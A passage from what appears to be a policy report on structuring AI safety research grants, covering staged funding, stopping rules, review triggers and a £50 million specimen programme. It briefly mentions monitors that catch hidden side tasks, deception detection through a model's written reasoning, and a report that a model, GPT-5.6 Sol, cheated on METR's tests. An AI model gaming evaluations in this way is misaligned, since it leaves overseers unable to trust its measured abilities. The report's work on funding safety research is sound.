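| Philanthropic funds | days to 8 months | weeks to 3 years | mostly at renewal | no renewal | one or two people, or donors with advisers | funders' own accounts |
| US terminations | not relevant | up to 5 years | one 30-day review in 2025 | changed government priorities | agencies, on the president's orders | court records and volunteers' counts |

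ARIA is the only funder in these cases that stopped something because AI had overtaken it, and it had no written rule for doing so. The best evidence on results comes from biology and energy, where a finding usually keeps its value for years.

### Close management or long security?

ARPA-E's record suggests that a funder limits its losses by watching projects closely, while the Howard Hughes study suggests that scientists do bolder work when their funding is secure. The 2018 paper on ARPA-E's model offers a way to reconcile these findings.

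In that paper, Azoulay and colleagues sort funders by who comes up with the ideas and who controls the work. HHMI leaves both to the researcher, while ARPA-E is heavily involved in both. Venture capitalists wait for others to bring them ideas but then get closely involved in the work. The Gates Foundation chooses the problem and leaves researchers free to explore it. DARPA, which ARPA-E and ARIA copied, has changed its style several times. It focused on choosing the right people in the 1960s and 1990s, but directors in the mid-1970s and from 2001 to 2008 relied on go/no-go reviews.

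Most of the conflict disappears if a funder commits to a team but not to its plan, as HHMI does. A safety funder could promise three years of salaries but approve the research plan for only one year at a time. It could also commit to funding shared tools for several years, because many teams need them whatever their current plans are.

This answer is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it. HHMI's results do not isolate the effect of job security, and its exceptional biologists could probably find a good new question more easily than a young safety group. Azoulay and colleagues also warn that mixing parts of different funding models may work less well than adopting one in full.

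Theory gives some support for letting teams change their plans. Carnehl and colleagues describe a model in which researchers accept lower salaries in exchange for choosing their own questions, and cite evidence that real scientists do so. If safety researchers are similar, this freedom might help a funder keep people whom AI companies could pay more. But the same model implies that some of them will move away from the work the funder wants.

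The nearest example for shared tools is ARIA's revised programme. Ammann describes its tooling work as long-term bets, while the applications teams use the AI that exists now. It is too early to say whether the bets have succeeded. METR replaced its own testing software after less than three years, which is a reason not to fund any tool for five years without checking that people use it.

### When yearly tranches beat one long commitment

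Take a three-year plan that costs £1 million a year. The funder can promise all £3 million at the start, or promise the first year and release the rest after a review. The review saves money when it ends an overtaken plan, but it can also end a sound one by mistake. Staging the money pays if

p(R − C) > (1 − p)eL + M.

Here p is the chance that AI overtakes the plan and the funder stops it, R is the money left at the review, and C is the cost of closing the project. On the other side, e is the chance of wrongly stopping a sound plan, L is the net loss if that happens (the value of the lost result minus the money saved by stopping), and M is the cost of the review.

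Let R be £2 million, C £0.25 million, e 10%, L £3 million and M £0.05 million. All five are assumptions, chosen to be plausible for a team of this size. They imply that a finished result is worth £4.75 million, since the funder saves £1.75 million by stopping. Solving for p gives the break-even point:

p = (eL + M) / (R − C + eL) = 0.35 / 2.05 = about 17%.

| Chance that AI overtakes the plan and the funder stops it | Expected saving | Expected loss from wrong stops | Cost of review | Net gain from staging |
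|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | £0.70 million | £0.18 million | £0.05 million | £0.47 million |
| 17% | £0.30 million | £0.25 million | £0.05 million | about zero |
| 10% | £0.18 million | £0.27 million | £0.05 million | −£0.15 million |

A new monitor for AI agents might well have a 40% chance of being overtaken within a year, compared with 10% or less for a piece of theory. If so, paying grants in yearly instalments would suit work on the monitor but harm the theoretical work.

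The break-even point depends heavily on how often reviewers wrongly stop sound plans. It is 6% if they stop 2% of sound plans and 36% if they stop 30%. The funder has better information about closing costs than about this error rate. ARIA's *Standard Grant Funding Letter* (2024) lets the agency ask a team at any time to estimate the unavoidable costs of ending its grant. A funder with such a clause can put a fairly good figure for C into the formula before each review.

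A second review, after two years, is harder to justify because only £1 million remains to be saved. With the same 10% error rate, it is worthwhile only if p is above 39%. The funder can lower that threshold to about 20% by requiring much stronger evidence before stopping a plan, so that it wrongly stops only 3% of sound plans. Reviewers should therefore become more reluctant to stop a plan as it nears its end.

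The formula leaves out how teams change their behavior when they know a review is coming. Manso's theory predicts that they will choose work that is less likely to fail. In the 40% case, this caution would cancel the gain from staging if it made the surviving results about 18% less valuable. Nobody has measured this effect in AI safety research.

Continuing to pay the team after stopping a plan reduces both problems. If stopping the plan was a mistake, the researchers can return to it once that becomes clear. If this cuts L from £3 million to £1 million, the break-even chance falls from 17% to 8%, and a review is worthwhile for many more plans. The researchers also have less reason to play safe, since they keep their jobs if their plan is stopped. A funder that keeps paying its teams can therefore be quite strict about which plans continue.

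### Specimen stopping rules

A plan can stop being worth funding in three ways, and each needs a different test. If any of the rules below applies, the funder ends the plan and gives the team up to three months to propose a new one.

The rule for missed milestones could read:

> If a team misses its milestones two quarters in a row, the programme manager holds a formal review within three weeks. The manager may let the plan continue or set one final milestone, due in three months. If the team misses the final milestone, the funder ends the plan, unless the cause was outside the team's control, such as illness or late payment.

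The two deadlines have some support in theory. Carnehl and colleagues report a model by Green and Taylor in which a project needs an intermediate step that the funder cannot verify. The best contract in that model has a soft first deadline and a hard second one. Much safety research fits the model, because an outsider can rarely tell whether a team has really found the promising approach it claims.

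The rule for an overtaken result needs a test that the funder and the team agree on before work starts. For example, a monitor might have to catch 90% of hidden side tasks while raising false alarms on 1% of honest work.

> The award specifies a test and a target score. If a publicly available tool appears to reach that score without costing users more, two outside experts repeat the test. If both confirm the score, the funder ends the plan unless the team shows within 30 days that its version would offer something important that the other tool lacks.

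Such advantages could include open code and independence from the company whose model the tool is meant to test. Without this exception, the rule would end independent safety tests whenever a company published its own.

A result can also become useless even when nobody has produced a better one. For example, a team might detect deception by reading the reasoning that AI models write out before they answer. If companies then switched to models that reason without readable text, the method might still work on the older models, but nobody would be running them.

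> The award names the intended users and the feature of AI systems that the result depends on. If no model on the funder's current list of leading models has that feature, or if every named user states in writing that it cannot use the result, the team has 60 days to find another use. If the team finds none, the funder ends the plan.

This third rule should not apply to basic theory, whose users may not exist yet. For other work, the funder would have to update its list of leading models every few months.

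Researchers will often be the first to notice that AI has overtaken their work, but they have little reason to report it if they would lose their funding. Carnehl and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which researchers who finish early give up the benefit of the remaining money. In the Green and Taylor model, the funder solves this by paying more for earlier success. If a team reports that AI has overtaken its plan, a safety funder could let it keep its full budget for a new plan and count the report in its favour at renewal.

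### Reviews on fixed dates or after a capability result

If AI is equally likely to overtake a plan on any day, a plan reviewed yearly will run for an average of six months after it is overtaken. For a team spending £1 million a year, that costs £500,000. Quarterly reviews cut the delay to about six weeks and the cost to £125,000. A funder could shorten the delay further with a capability-triggered review, which begins when an AI model passes a test that the funder and the team chose in advance.

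Fixed review dates are still useful for checking whether a team is making progress. Carnehl and colleagues discuss a model by Ball and Knoepfle in which a funder pays for inspections to check that a researcher is working. The funder should inspect at regular intervals if the work makes a breakthrough more likely, and at random times if it prevents a breakdown. Most research fits the first case, though maintaining a shared tool may be closer to the second. The model does not cover projects overtaken by advances in AI, because how hard a team works has no effect on an AI company's next release.

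A trigger can easily go off by mistake. If AI has overtaken 100 of 1,000 projects, and a benchmark flags 90% of these but also 15% of the sound ones, the funder gets 90 correct alarms and 135 false ones. If the funder acts only on projects flagged by a second, independent test with the same error rates too, 81 correct alarms and about 20 false ones remain. The share of false alarms falls from 60% to 20%, but the funder misses nine more overtaken projects.

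Two tests are seldom fully independent, because a model that cheats on one, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests, may cheat on the other. Automatic scoring can also be wrong, as it was for many of the repairs in the study of DARPA's contest. A benchmark score should therefore only start a review, and people should read some of the model's answers before the funder ends a grant.

ARIA stopped its competition because of a trend in general AI ability. A trigger tied to the project's own task would have shown more directly whether ordinary models could already do the planned work.

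Another ARIA programme, *AI Scientist*, contains a useful idea for such triggers. In its nine-month projects, AI systems plan and run scientific experiments. Each project has one problem that the system should be able to solve and one on which it will probably struggle. ARIA (2025) planned to fund five or six organisations this way because it was unsure what current systems could do.

A safety funder could ask every team to keep a similar pair of tasks and run both on each major new model. If a model failed the easy task, the test would probably be broken. If it passed the hard one, the funder would begin a review. The tasks would have to stay private because AI companies might otherwise train on them.

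Frequent model releases could overwhelm a team with reviews. A limit of one triggered review per quarter would prevent this, and the funder could combine that review with the regular quarterly check if the two fell close together.

### A five-year, £50 million programme

The design below applies these rules to a public programme about twice the size of the Alignment Project's first round. The shares are judgements and do not follow from the formula.

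| Purpose | Money | What it pays for | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings about particular models | £5 million (10%) | 40 grants of £125,000 for 3 to 6 months | final report only |
| Methods, such as monitors and safety tests | £12 million (24%) | 20 one-year plans at £400,000, half of them with a second year | quarterly, and when triggered |
| Theory and trained people | £15 million (30%) | 5 teams at £1 million a year for 3 years | yearly, and when triggered for applied work |
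| Shared tools | £5 million (10%) | one maintenance group for 5 years | yearly check on use |
| Reserve | £9 million (18%) | new subjects, larger computing budgets, renewals | yearly decision on what to release |
| Notice and closing pay | £1.5 million (3%) | three months' funding for teams that lose support | none |
| Selection and reviews | £2.5 million (5%) | staff, outside experts, repeated tests | yearly audit |

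Theory, people and tools get the largest share because they keep their value longest. Grants for findings about particular models get less, but they have to start quickly to be useful. A two-week decision seems realistic for £125,000. The AI company Thinking Machines, in its *Safety Research Grants* call, asks for a one-page research summary and promises to review proposals within a week of the deadline. For its philanthropic *Secure AI Grant*, Foresight Institute aims to decide within eight weeks of each deadline, which would be reasonable for the larger awards.

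Three of the five teams would start in the first year and two in the third. The funder would therefore commit only £14 million for three years or longer at the start: £9 million for the first three teams and £5 million for shared tools. It would choose the other two teams two years later, when it knows more about AI. If the trend since 2023 continues, AI's time horizon will double about 14 times in five years, so nobody can sensibly write the programme's fourth-year agenda today.

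About 14 projects would run at any time, fewer than the 20 or so that one ARPA-E programme director supports. Two full reviews for each of the five large teams would cost £500,000, at the £50,000 per review assumed earlier. That leaves £2 million, or £400,000 a year, for staff and everything else.

The reserve works only if the funder can carry money from one year to the next. Under DSIT's *Grant Funding Agreement*, the department can reclaim a team's unspent money at the end of each financial year. This encourages teams to spend early, even when better models or cheaper computing might be only months away. In the 1960s, ARPA (now DARPA) had "no-year money", as officials called it, which it could carry into a later year if the money was still uncommitted. A five-year safety programme would need a similar arrangement.

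Its contract would also have to give teams more freedom and more protection than the two British contracts do.

| Term | DSIT | ARIA | Specimen programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice without a breach of contract | 30 working days | 60 days | three months, on stated grounds only |
| Staff costs after termination | none | normal redundancy costs for named staff hired for the project | full pay during the notice period |
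| Changes by the team | only with a signed variation | only with written agreement | models and software freely, research question after an answer within 10 working days |
| Disputes about termination | excluded from the normal procedure | included in the normal procedure | decision by an outsider within three weeks |

A team could switch to a new model without permission, as long as it recorded the change and reran a small part of its earlier work for comparison. To change its research question, a team would have to ask the funder, but it could go ahead if the funder didn't reply within ten working days.

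ARIA lets a grant follow a key researcher to another organisation if both organisations and ARIA agree. This rule suits a commitment to people, and researchers are more likely to move during a longer commitment, so the specimen programme should copy it.

The £1.5 million for notice and closing pay would cover three more months for the ten method projects that do not get a second year, at £100,000 each. It would also cover two of the five large teams, at £250,000 each. If the funder had to close more teams, it would draw on the reserve.

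Who can stop funding should depend on how much damage a mistaken decision would do. The programme manager could refuse a second year or end a plan for missed milestones without asking anyone. The manager would need confirmation from the two outside experts to end an overtaken plan. Only a panel with a majority of outsiders could end support for a whole team, either for misconduct or for failing to produce an acceptable new plan. Ministers could cancel future rounds and reclaim the unused reserve, but they could not end signed awards because their priorities had changed. DSIT would have to give up its present power to end any grant with notice.

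Parts of this design already appear in funders' calls. The call for *ARIA Scaling Trust*, a programme on trust and security between AI agents, separates tools from fundamental research. Tool projects last 3 to 12 months and receive £200,000 to £2 million, and all participants must be able to use the tools in a shared testing arena. For fundamental research, ARIA offers £2 million to £3 million for each research centre and £100,000 to £300,000 for each exploratory project. The Foresight Institute funds short and multi-year work and may pay larger or longer grants in tranches. As published, neither call commits to funding a team for several years while approving its research plan for only a short period at a time.

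### Objections to the design

Arguably, too much depends on choosing five teams well. They receive 30% of the money, and a panel that values past work will tend to pick people it already knows. Carnehl and colleagues describe a model by Maurer and Scotchmer that suggests a partial remedy. The funder supports every first-time applicant once, and afterwards only those who delivered. Here, the funder could use the 20 one-year method plans as that first round and choose the two later teams mainly from groups that did well on them. In the model, however, the prospect of future funding motivates only researchers who expect to have more good ideas and value the money enough, so it may not motivate people with offers from AI companies.

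The programme also needs an unusually good manager. According to Azoulay and colleagues, ARPA-E and DARPA can hire outside normal civil service rules and pay more competitive salaries. An ordinary department might have to give the same authority to someone with much less technical knowledge, which would raise the error rate e. At a 30% error rate, yearly tranches lose money unless p exceeds 36%. A department that cannot recruit such a manager would do better with a simpler programme that funds people and tools for fixed terms and makes decisions only at renewal.

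If AI progress slows, the reviews could cost more than they save. Suppose each doubling of the time horizon brings a 15% chance that AI overtakes a plan, and that reviewers catch every case. At a doubling time of 4.3 months, the chance over the first year is about 36%, well above the 17% break-even. At a doubling time of 12 months, it is 15%, so a single commitment is slightly better. The funder should therefore recalculate the review schedule each year.

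Companies and teams could also exploit the rule on overtaken results. A company that disliked an independent evaluation of its model might release a free but poor substitute to try to end the grant. A team might propose a test so odd that no public tool would ever pass it. The outside experts should catch most poor substitutes. Odd tests are harder to prevent, so the funder would probably have to write the tests itself, with advice from the teams.

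The programme would spend £50 million on an untested combination of rules. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that existing agencies could learn a lot by varying how often they review projects and how long they fund them. This programme could randomly assign its 20 method projects to quarterly or yearly reviews. But with ten projects in each group, it could reliably detect only a very large difference, such as a success rate of 80% against 20%. Several funders would have to run the same trial together to detect a smaller one.
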